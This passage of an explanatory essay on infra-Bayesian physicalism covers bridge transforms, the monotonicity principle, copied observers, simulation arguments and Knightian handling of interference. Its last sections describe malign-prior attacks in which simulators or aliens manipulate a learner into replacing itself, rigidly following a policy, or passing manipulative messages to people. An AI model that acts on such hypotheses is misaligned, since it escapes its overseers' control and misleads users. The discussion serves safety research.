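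Let u(on) be the probability that the program does not run and the lamp is on, and let u(off) be the same for the lamp being off. "Make it 0" deletes none of this weight and moves it all to output 0, where the lamp is on with probability 0.2 and off with probability 0.8. "Make it 1" moves it to output 1, where the figures are 0.9 and 0.1. Both rules have to pass, so

u(on) ≤ min(0.2, 0.9) = 0.2 and u(off) ≤ min(0.8, 0.1) = 0.1.

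The probability that the world does not run the program is therefore at most 0.3. For example, a lamp could ignore the program 30 per cent of the time and show its output the rest of the time. In general, the limit is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two physical distributions. For a lamp, that distance is the difference between its two chances of being on.

| Chance the lamp is on if the output is 0 | Chance the lamp is on if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program does not run | Highest probability that it does |
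|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is always 1. If the open set contains only the true output, changing the output deletes the triple, so no weight remains that could fail the test. We can therefore use the transform to show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't.

Kosoy and Appel accept this because a finer ontology might reveal that the program runs. In the last row of the table, the lamp's state does not reveal the output. Suppose the agent refines its physical states to include a magnetic trace inside the lamp that is present exactly when the output is 1. The highest probability that the program does not run then falls from 1 to 0. They want a refinement to narrow the agent's beliefs about running programs and never widen them, so the coarse hypothesis has to allow from the start that the program runs.

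If the agent's hypotheses use different physical states, it transforms each hypothesis separately, discards the physical states, and then averages the results using its prior. Averaging first could destroy information. Suppose the lamp always matches the program's output under one hypothesis and never matches it under another. The program runs under both hypotheses. But if the agent mixes them equally without recording which is which, the lamp is on with probability one half whatever the output, so the mixture no longer implies that the program runs.

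### Why doesn't an ordinary probability work?

Suppose a hypothesis gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2, and the lamp has nothing to do with the program. A distribution that gives probability 1 to the world not running the program fails the second test, even though the setup naturally suggests that the world may not be running it. It fails because "make it 0" puts a weight of 1 on output 0, and the hypothesis allows only 1/2. In the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy explained that with ordinary probabilities the transform makes more or less every program run all the time. Asking whether the world depends on the output is meaningful only if the hypothesis leaves that output open.

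Knightian uncertainty about its own program also lets the agent compare actions. It evaluates an action by keeping only the distributions in which its program is certain to choose that action. If its credal set leaves the choice completely open, the set contains such distributions for every action. An agent with a single distribution that gave "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1 could evaluate neither action, because it would have to discard that distribution in both cases.

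The agent applies this restriction only to histories it has lived through, meaning that the world also ran its program at every earlier step. Otherwise it would have to take into account copies that someone had started with false memories. It could then never trust its memory, so it could not learn.

### What carries a goal across?

In this theory, rewards depend on what programs output and which programs the world runs, but not directly on physical states. A selfish agent can value the world running the agent's source code on pleasant inputs. A paperclip maximizer can choose a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and value the world running simulations of that model that contain many paperclips. Such goals keep their meaning when the agent changes its mind about what the world is made of, because they are not defined in terms of physical states.

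This commits the agent to computationalism, the view that what matters about a thing is the computation it carries out. A simulated paperclip is then worth as much as a metal one. Filan asked Kosoy about two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and simulates classical physics, and one that runs on classical physics and simulates quantum mechanics. Kosoy answered that the agent's goals could not really distinguish them.

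In an online exchange, a reader asked how an infra-Bayesian agent translates between ontologies. The reader would normally treat rival ontologies as separate possibilities within a larger framework. The reply was that the translation comes from computationalism, and that infra-Bayesianism is one ingredient in a particular way of implementing computationalism. The agent bases its goals on the computations that each ontology contains. It needs Knightian uncertainty because it cannot assign ordinary probabilities to parts of the computational universe, such as the outputs of its own source code.

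Credal sets make the bridge transform possible, but goals survive a change of ontology because the theory adopts one permanent ontology for them. Imprecise probability therefore does not solve ontological crises by itself. Kosoy has similarly said that the theory deals with the problem by asserting that computations are the correct ontology. The theory does not help someone who cares whether a paperclip is made of metal. Beliefs do not need translating, since each hypothesis keeps its own physical states and the agent compares hypotheses through the programs that run under each one.

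Even under computationalism, someone has to restate the original goal as a goal about programs. This is harder if the physics behind the goal was wrong, because the real world may not run the programs that the mistaken theory describes. Kosoy suggests treating a rough theory as an incomplete one, with Knightian uncertainty about whatever it leaves out. That works for missing details, but it is less clear how to handle a theory whose definite claims were false.

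### More programs can never be worse

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, so it also restricts which goals an agent can act on. The critical essay *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates this with an offer in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years.

Suppose the agent's reward is −10 if the world runs the torture and 0 if it doesn't, plus 1 if the world runs the child's enjoyment of the ice cream. The agent can't rule out that the torture is already happening somewhere too small to see, so the worst case includes the −10 whatever it does. In the worst case, nobody enjoys the ice cream unless the agent provides it. Accepting the offer is therefore worth −10 + 1 = −9 and refusing is worth −10, so the agent accepts.

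In general, the agent acts as if its reward never falls when more programs run. Let R(y, α) be the reward when y is the correct assignment of outputs and α is the open set. The monotonicity principle requires

R(y, α) ≥ R(y, β) whenever α is contained in β,

because a smaller open set means that the world runs more. If a designer supplies a reward that breaks this rule, the agent behaves as if R(y, β) were the lowest reward for any open set within β that contains y.

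For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never bad. An agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room has to rank seeing both first and seeing neither last, even if its designer wanted it to dislike green. Two such agents cannot have opposite goals, because if R and −R both satisfy the principle, running more programs can neither raise nor lower R, and neither agent has any reason to care what runs. Alice and Bob, who played matching pennies, would do better to cooperate so that the world runs both of their programs on the input "I won".

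The critic finds this unacceptable, since most people think creating someone to suffer is bad. The essay also argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism to any infra-Bayesian agent that thinks each exact repetition of an experience adds less badness than the last. If the badness of torture grows with the square root of the number of identical victims, and a trillion of them may already exist in places nobody has looked, one more adds only about half a millionth as much as the first. The agent assumes that those places contain the torture but not the ice cream, whereas a Bayesian has no reason to expect more of one than of the other.

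Kosoy replied that the problem arises only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. This is a good answer for infra-Bayesianism in general, because a law can limit hidden suffering just as it can limit the probability of a stroke. But the answer fails for the original physicalist theory, where the transform removes any such limit.

Kosoy and Appel had already called the principle odd and offered several responses. The one they found most plausible is that people are not perfect physicalists, since they evolved to treat their own minds as special. Another is that an agent can never be sure death is the end, so the chance of an afterlife could make death better than the worst case. They also suggested that the formalism might be wrong, or that people might have to accept its conclusions. Kosoy has since described an AI that privileges its user's point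 of view and takes its rewards from what the user does and sees. These rewards can be negative without difficulty, but the agent again needs bridge rules, now for the user.

The most direct repair is the conservative bridge transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Roughly, it starts from the distributions in which the world runs as little computation as the hypothesis allows. Under this transform, if the lamp is on half the time whatever the program outputs, the world does not run the program. An agent can then prefer that a program not run, and can refuse the offer of torture and ice cream.

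The repair has a drawback even when the physical world has only one possible state. If the agent knows nothing about the program's output, the conservative transform makes the agent certain that the world does not run the program. If the agent narrows its hypothesis to "the output is 1", it becomes certain that the world does run the program. The added information thus introduces a possibility that the agent had excluded, when it should only remove possibilities. Kosoy and Appel had feared that a fix of this kind would damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody can yet tell whether it does, because the 2025 work doesn't define regret for physicalist agents, let alone bound it. In 2022 Kosoy described only a simple guarantee she expected to be provable: if a harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent does as well as if it had known from the start.

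### Quantum mechanics

Kosoy sees quantum mechanics as a test for the theory, because physicists agree on what quantum mechanics predicts but not on what it implies about the world. The Born rule gives the probabilities of the results when any one quantity is measured, but for many pairs of quantities, no experiment can measure both at once. For example, an electron's spin might be equally likely to come out up or down along one axis, and equally likely to come out left or right along another.

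In Kosoy's reading, the universe measures every quantity. Each result follows the Born rule, but the correlations between results are subject to complete Knightian uncertainty. For the electron, the probability of "up and left" can be anything from 0 to 1/2. She believes that applying the bridge transform to this hypothesis reproduces all the usual predictions and settles questions such as whether the wave function exists.

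She told Filan that this work was very preliminary and that she had sketched a proof but worked out the details only for simple special cases. A later essay on the subject gives several examples, but some of its proofs use the monotonicity principle, so those proofs may not hold for the conservative transform. Reproducing the known predictions would show that the theory can accommodate quantum mechanics, but it would not favour this reading over others that make the same predictions.

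### Copied observers

For a physicalist agent, the number of copies of an observer in a universe has no meaning. The world either runs the agent's program on a given input or does not, perhaps with some probability. Some philosophers think instead that an observer is ten times as likely to be in a universe with ten copies of it as in a universe with one. Kosoy argues that nobody can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is harder to count the copies in a single computer that performs every step twice to catch errors, or in one with thicker wires. Copies that see different things still count separately, because they correspond to different inputs.

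In the original theory, a selfish agent's reward depends on its best-off copy. Kosoy and Appel called this rule somewhat arbitrary, and other rules also satisfy monotonicity, such as summing values over the programs that run. The conservative transform also permits rules that break monotonicity.

Kosoy has also studied copying without physicalism, in a model where the number of copies does matter. Suppose pressing a button sends a robot to room 0 or room 1 with equal probability. The robot then chooses whether to duplicate any robot in room 0 or any robot in room 1. If all the robots always choose room 0, two thirds of the resulting robots remember the button leading to room 0, compared with one third if they always choose room 1.

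The apparent effect of the button therefore depends on what the robots do afterwards. An ordinary environment cannot have this property, because its probabilities can depend only on earlier actions. A law can represent it as it does Newcomb's problem, with an adversary who guesses the robots' policy and picks one history from the population that policy would produce. If such laws are learnable, the average robot should eventually do nearly as well as the law guarantees. Kosoy thinks this should hold for any fixed way of weighting the copies. She also expects the guarantee to equal the best average reward any policy could achieve, but has not verified this.

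## Must a hypothesis allow for unmodelled possibilities, such as living in a simulation?

An agent that bets on red and black may know that it has not thought of everything. A green ball may come out of the urn, a demon may be deceiving the agent, or the casino may be a computer simulation whose operators can change the odds. The agent's laws include none of these possibilities, and it has to decide whether they should.

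### Simulations that interfere and simulations that don't

Suppose the casino exists only inside a computer, and the program keeps arm B's chance of paying a dollar between 0.4 and 0.6. The gambler's law about arm B is then true, because it leaves open what the casino is made of. Always pulling B still guarantees an average of at least 40 cents a round.

The gambler could refine the ontology by splitting every state into a simulated version and an unsimulated one. As with cloudy and sunny days, the refined law keeps all the old guarantees if rewards don't depend on the new distinction. Some agents' rewards do depend on it. For example, an agent might think that helping people counts only if they are outside a simulation. If its law leaves open whether they are, the benefit of helping them has a lower expectation of zero.

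The operators might also interfere. If they stop arm B from paying after round 50, the gambler's law is false, as is every other law in the class that excludes such a stoppage, and the guarantee of 40 cents no longer holds. The guarantee still holds if they only vary arm B's chance of paying between 0.4 and 0.6, however they like, because the law already permits that.

### Four ways to treat the possibility

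Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent's law guarantees an average of 0.8 from one arm and 0.6 from another. If the agent worries about interference, it can do one of four things:

- Leave the law as it is, and accept that the guarantee fails if somebody interferes.
- Add a separate law about interference, with its own prior probability.
- Contaminate the existing law, so that anything can happen with some small probability ε.
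- Replace the law with one that permits anything.

Contamination replaces the credal set C with

C_ε = { (1 − ε)p + εq : p in C, q any distribution }.

The worst p and the worst q can occur together, so an arm whose guarantee was v now has the guarantee

(1 − ε)v + ε × (worst reward).

The worst reward here is 0, so with ε = 0.1 the two arms are worth 0.72 and 0.54.

| Treatment | Value of the 0.8 arm | Value of the 0.6 arm | Choice |
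|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.8 arm |
| Separate law with prior probability 0.1, under which every arm may pay nothing | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.8 arm |
| Contamination of both arms, ε = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.8 arm |
| Contamination of the 0.8 arm only, ε = 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.6 arm |
| A law that permits anything | 0 | 0 | Tie |

If the agent contaminates both arms equally, their ranking stays the same for any ε below 1. The ranking can change only if interference threatens some actions more than others. For example, if it threatens only the 0.8 arm, that arm loses its lead once ε exceeds 0.25. A vague suspicion of interference therefore gives the agent no reason to act differently unless it has some idea of which actions would be affected.

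The law that permits anything is uninformative. Every policy has zero regret under it, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one arm to the other.

A separate law and a contaminated law can give the same values at the start and still lead to different behaviour later. Suppose a third arm always gives a reward of 0.73 and nobody can tamper with it. An agent whose only law contaminates the other two arms with ε = 0.1 values the better of them at 0.72, so it prefers the third arm and has no regret if it pulls that arm forever. If nobody ever interferes, it loses 0.07 a round compared with the 0.8 arm. An agent that keeps the original law and puts the tampering in a separate one must do better to learn the class. If the original law is true, its average reward has to approach 0.8, so a patient agent will test the 0.8 arm. Putting the tampering in a separate law is therefore usually better,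 provided that the tests don't lose the agent too much reward.

### Isolated and permanent interference

The figure of 0.72 assumes that interference spoils one round at a time. Suppose instead that in every round there is a chance of 0.1 that the operators stop all rewards for good. The 0.8 arm then guarantees a total of only

0.8 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 7.2,

however long the game lasts. Over 1,000 rounds, that is less than 0.01 a round. No policy can guarantee an average above zero in the long run, so this law ends up almost as uninformative as the one that permits anything. A single chance of 0.1 for the whole game does much less damage, since it leaves a guarantee of 0.72 a round.

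Whether interference is permanent matters most when it affects only one action. Suppose each pull of the 0.8 arm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing interference, while the 0.6 arm is safe. If the interference removes one round's reward, the 0.8 arm still averages 0.7992 a round. If it ends all rewards, always pulling the 0.8 arm guarantees an expected total of less than 800, and always pulling the 0.6 arm is better in any game longer than about 600 rounds.

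Permanent interference can also be a trap. Suppose that under one law the operators stop all rewards forever if the agent ever pulls the 0.8 arm, and under a second law they do so if it ever pulls the 0.6 arm. As with the two doors, the agent can find out which law is true only by pulling an arm that might end all rewards. Let q be the probability that its first pull is on the 0.8 arm. In a long game, its average regret is at least about 0.6q under the first law and 0.8(1 − q) under the second. Whatever q is, at least one of these is 0.34 or more, so the agent cannot learn the two laws together.

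If interference is isolated, the agent can usually recover. Ten false results among 1,000 pulls change an arm's average by at most 0.01, which hardly matters to a gambler who compares averages and keeps testing. But even one false result can matter a great deal to a gambler who draws a permanent conclusion from it. In the original casino, arm B paid half the time and arm A paid 20 per cent of the time. If the operators fake a payout on the first pull of A, a gambler who stays with A after a win loses an expected 30 cents per round compared with playing B, or $29.70 over the next 99 rounds.

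### The meteor

In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, one reader asked about an agent that plays a bandit game in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. The reader wanted the agent to think only about the game, partly to avoid evaluating every possibility, but saw that ignoring the rest of the world can be optimistic, if it contains a meteor, or pessimistic, if it contains a large space full of better games.

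The reply was that something close to this happens automatically. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 95 per cent to the game proceeding as normal and 5 per cent to a law under which anything could happen. Under the second law, every action has the same score, because the agent may die whatever it does. The value of a policy π is

0.95 × V_normal(π) + 0.05 × V_doom(π),

and if V_doom is the same for every policy, it cannot affect which policy is best. A "meteor of bliss" that makes everything wonderful forever drops out for the same reason.

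The reader objected that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, might still be worth something under the threat of a meteor. An agent that chooses by the worst case would then spend much of its time saying them. The defender agreed that this was right for an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, but not for one that gives a high probability to a law under which the meteor almost certainly won't come. That agent would change its behaviour because of the meteor only where doing so required little sacrifice, such as by calling its parents.

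Some invented numbers make the difference clear. In the table, phoning costs very little of the day's winnings.

| Plan for the day | Value if the game is normal | Guarantee if the meteor may fall | Value with weights of 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble all day | 80 | 0 | 76.00 |
| Phone parents, then gamble | 79.9 | 3 | 76.06 |
| Say goodbyes all day | 10 | 5 | 9.75 |

With full Knightian uncertainty, the agent spends the whole day saying goodbye, because 5 is the highest value it can guarantee. With the weights, it makes the call and then gambles. If the meteor law's weight were below about 3.2 per cent, the agent would not make the call.

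The same reasoning applies to simulations. The possibility that the operators will switch everything off today, whatever anyone does, doesn't affect which action is best, but the possibility that they reward or punish particular actions can. This effect is limited if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one action beats another by 0.2 under the normal law. A law about interference then needs a weight of more than 1/6 to reverse the choice, even if it gives the first action a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. Much therefore depends on where the weights come from.

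### The Bayesian catch-all

A Bayesian's catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", could act as an alarm by gaining probability when the other hypotheses predict badly. But it doesn't specify how likely any observation is, so the agent has to invent those likelihoods.

The invented numbers, including how many possible results the agent lists, can decide whether it comes to favour the catch-all. Suppose an agent gives its catch-all a probability of 1 per cent, then sees 20 yes-or-no results to which its other hypotheses together give a probability of 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion. If the agent treats the results under the catch-all as fair coin flips, their probability is 1 in 2^20. This raises the odds of the catch-all by a factor of 1,024 and its probability to 91 per cent. If the agent had instead listed a third possible result, which never occurred, and treated all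 three as equally likely, the 20 results would have a probability of 1 in 3^20, and the probability of the catch-all would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

Even with a probability of 91 per cent, the catch-all hypothesis doesn't specify an expected reward for any arm, so the agent has to invent those numbers too. The catch-all is mainly useful as a reason to look for new hypotheses.

A law that permits anything avoids the invented numbers, but it also fails as a way to detect that the other laws have been refuted. If any other observation could have led to the worst reward, the infra-Bayesian update sets this law's weight to zero. An infra-Bayesian agent can notice that its data have refuted all its informative laws, but the update rule does not supply the new laws it then needs.

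### Does living in a simulation deserve any weight?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced civilizations could run enormous numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors. By his estimate, a planet-mass computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2024) sets out the argument that many readers draw from this. If simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, someone with little other evidence about which kind they are is probably simulated. Bostrom himself does not conclude that we are probably simulated, and he seems to give a probability of only about 1/3 to simulated people being so large a majority.

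The argument also has difficulty supporting its own premise. Someone inside a simulation sees only the simulated world, and has little information about how many people live outside it or how many simulations they run. Thomas avoids this by asking what a person should expect if they are unsimulated, since their ordinary evidence then does describe the outside world. He proves that, if someone knows only that they belong to a certain group of people,

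odds of being simulated ≥ expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in the group, given that one is unsimulated.

The proof assumes that people should match their probabilities to the proportions in the group. In his example, an unsimulated person would give a probability of 0.9 to there being no simulated people and 0.1 to there being 100 for each unsimulated person, so the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 10. If being unsimulated in a world with simulations has a weight of 1, then being unsimulated in a world without them has a weight of 9, and being simulated has a weight of 100. The odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 10, even though an unsimulated person would think there were probably no simulations.

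The result depends on which group a person uses. Thomas suggests the group of people living on slight variants of twenty-first-century Earth, but a person may know more than that they belong to it. For instance, the universe appears to be vast and mostly lifeless, and a simulation could fake that appearance more easily than it could reproduce such a universe. Knowing that the universe really is vast and lifeless would therefore be much stronger evidence against being simulated than knowing only that it looks that way. Thomas tentatively defends the argument against this objection but has no decisive answer.

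He also rejects the common idea that finding a laboratory full of simulations would make it more likely that we live in a simulation. Suppose the outside world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and the process stops there. About 99 per cent of the worlds are then simulated worlds that contain no simulations, so finding simulations could be evidence that we live in the outside world.

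The figure of 10 also depends on a probability that nobody knows well. If an agent's credal set allows any probability from 0 to 0.1 for the 100-to-1 case, the same calculation gives a probability of being simulated anywhere from 0 to 10/11. The argument is therefore a good reason not to assign zero probability to being simulated, but it provides little basis for choosing a precise value.

It also doesn't supply a value for ε, because most of the simulations it counts might leave their inhabitants alone. Even if an agent accepts odds of ten to one that it is in a simulation, the chance of interference within a simulation has to be at least 27.5 per cent before ε reaches 0.25, where the 0.8 arm lost its lead. One danger is that the operators end the simulation. Thomas quotes a 2006 suggestion by Jenkins that this would probably happen once the technology to create simulations became widespread,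 which would make long-range plans futile. He calls this highly speculative. If an agent did take it seriously, long projects would be like the exposed arm. For example, a project worth 0.8 with a 30 per cent chance of never finishing is worth less than a safe 0.6 today.

### Why a simulation can look simple

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, examines how far a preference for simple hypotheses justifies dismissing simulations, which add computers and operators to the world. A simulation can contain people who run another simulation, and so on without limit, so there is a simplest case, with no simulations, but no most complex one. Because the probabilities of all the cases must add up to 1, a prior that treats complexity consistently has to give less probability to each further layer. Living in the real world is then more probable than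 living at any single depth of simulation.

Bradley thinks this support is weak, because all the simulated cases together would still be more probable than the real world. Whether they would be depends on how quickly the probability falls with each layer of simulation. If each layer is half as probable as the one before, the case with no simulations has a probability of 0.5. If each is a tenth as probable, it has 0.9, and if each is nine tenths as probable, it has only 0.1. Simplicity alone does not determine which of these priors to use.

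A learner that measures complexity by program length may even favour the simulation hypothesis. To predict what a camera will show, the ordinary hypothesis needs a long bridge rule as well as the laws of physics. Suppose agents in another universe with simple laws simulate the learner and write its observations somewhere easy to describe, such as a row of electron spins. A hypothesis that reads the observations from there needs a much shorter bridge rule.

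Each bit saved doubles a hypothesis's prior probability relative to its rivals. Kosoy told Filan that the saving might be 100 bits, a factor of about 10^30, which would leave the learner practically certain that it was in a simulation. The simulation hypothesis explains why the learner is this particular machine and not, say, a clump of dust, because the simulators want to influence this machine, whereas under the ordinary hypothesis that is a brute fact.

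Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how such simulators could exploit the learner. They make the simulation match the learner's world exactly until they choose to make it diverge, so no observation before then counts against the simulation hypothesis. In Kosoy's version, the hypothesis predicts that something wonderful will happen if the learner replaces itself with a different program, and something horrible if it does not. The learner replaces itself, and the wonderful event does not occur. This refutes the hypothesis, but the learner no longer exists. In another version, the hypothesis predicts disaster if the learner ever departs from a certain policy. A learner that believes this always follows the policy, so it never tests the prediction.

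The danger can arise whenever the learner's prior gives the hypothesis a high weight, even if nobody is running such a simulation. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that the learner would have to work out in some detail what the simulators want, which only a very capable learner could do. Laws alone do not remove the danger, because an agent with silent laws about the ordinary world could still have a shorter law about the simulators, and that law could end up with nearly all the weight.

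### Would physicalism remove the advantage?

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the ordinary hypothesis needs no bridge rule, so the simulators gain nothing by offering a shorter one. Kosoy and Appel claim in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* only that the malign hypotheses are "not overwhelmingly likely compared to the true hypothesis", not that the attack is impossible.

This weaker claim could be enough for a defence by consensus, in which the agent acts only when all its plausible hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a person or waits. Such an agent consults every hypothesis whose weight is within some factor of the highest. A factor of ten is enough to include the true hypothesis if the malign one is ten times as probable, but if the malign one is 10^30 times as probable, the agent would have to consult so many unlikely hypotheses that they would hardly ever agree.

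Kosoy also hoped for a theorem to support the claim. Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior, and know each other's current probabilities for an event, cannot disagree about it. Kosoy regards the simulation attack as a failure of such agreement, since an AI and its user live in the same universe but only the AI concludes that it is in a simulation. Their priors differ because each starts from its own point of view. In 2022 she told Filan she conjectured an agreement theorem for physicalist agents, which would rule out such failures.

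Kosoy added that some agents might discover physicalism without starting from it. To state that hypothesis, an agent would need a short description of its own program. AIXI, an idealized agent built on Solomonoff induction, has no such description because its program is infinitely long. An agent with access to a powerful enough computer might be able to state it. The bridge-rule problem could then be milder for ordinary agents than the attack suggests, although Kosoy still sees advantages in starting with physicalism.

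Another proposed repair keeps bridge rules but reduces the penalty for complicated ones. In an online exchange, one researcher suggested choosing the laws of physics with a prior that favours short descriptions, and the bridge rule with a prior that favours rules that are easy to compute, even if they are long. A complicated camera would then lower the prior probability of the ordinary hypothesis very little. Another researcher feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. The first replied that most flaws would also mislead the attackers, who would waste their efforts on the wrong universes, but neither researcher had a proof.

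The essay *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* raises a doubt that would remain even if bridge rules added no complexity to a hypothesis. In its example, people use a learner to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. Alien civilizations could build many learners of the same kind and feed them the same data up to the prediction, followed by a message designed to manipulate the people who read it. Most of the learners that had seen those data would then be about to receive an alien message, so a learner that takes into account that it could be any of them should predict one too.

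Instead of running simulations, the aliens could use real planets as zoos, keep real people there in sealed rooms, and change what those people write. One answer is to give more weight to learners whose decisions affect more of the universe, because an ordinary Earth probably has more influence than a zoo. But designing a measure of influence requires knowing in advance which parts of the universe matter. If the measure overvalues some region of space, the aliens can give their zoos access to it. Penalizing long computations may not help either, since a hypothesis could use a short computation to estimate how common zoos are without simulating any.

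Kosoy's physicalism offers a partial answer. In it, the number of copies of an observer in a universe has no meaning, so a million zoos do not outweigh one Earth merely by being more numerous. For the same reason, a physicalist would not accept that the odds of being simulated follow from counting observers. But until the data diverge, the agent's program receives the same input on Earth and in the zoos, so it makes the same choice in all of them. To choose well, it needs rewards that correctly value what that choice does in each place. A participant in the discussion under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* made a similar point and added that if the agent learns its rewards by watching a human teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions about that teacher can also corrupt its rewards.
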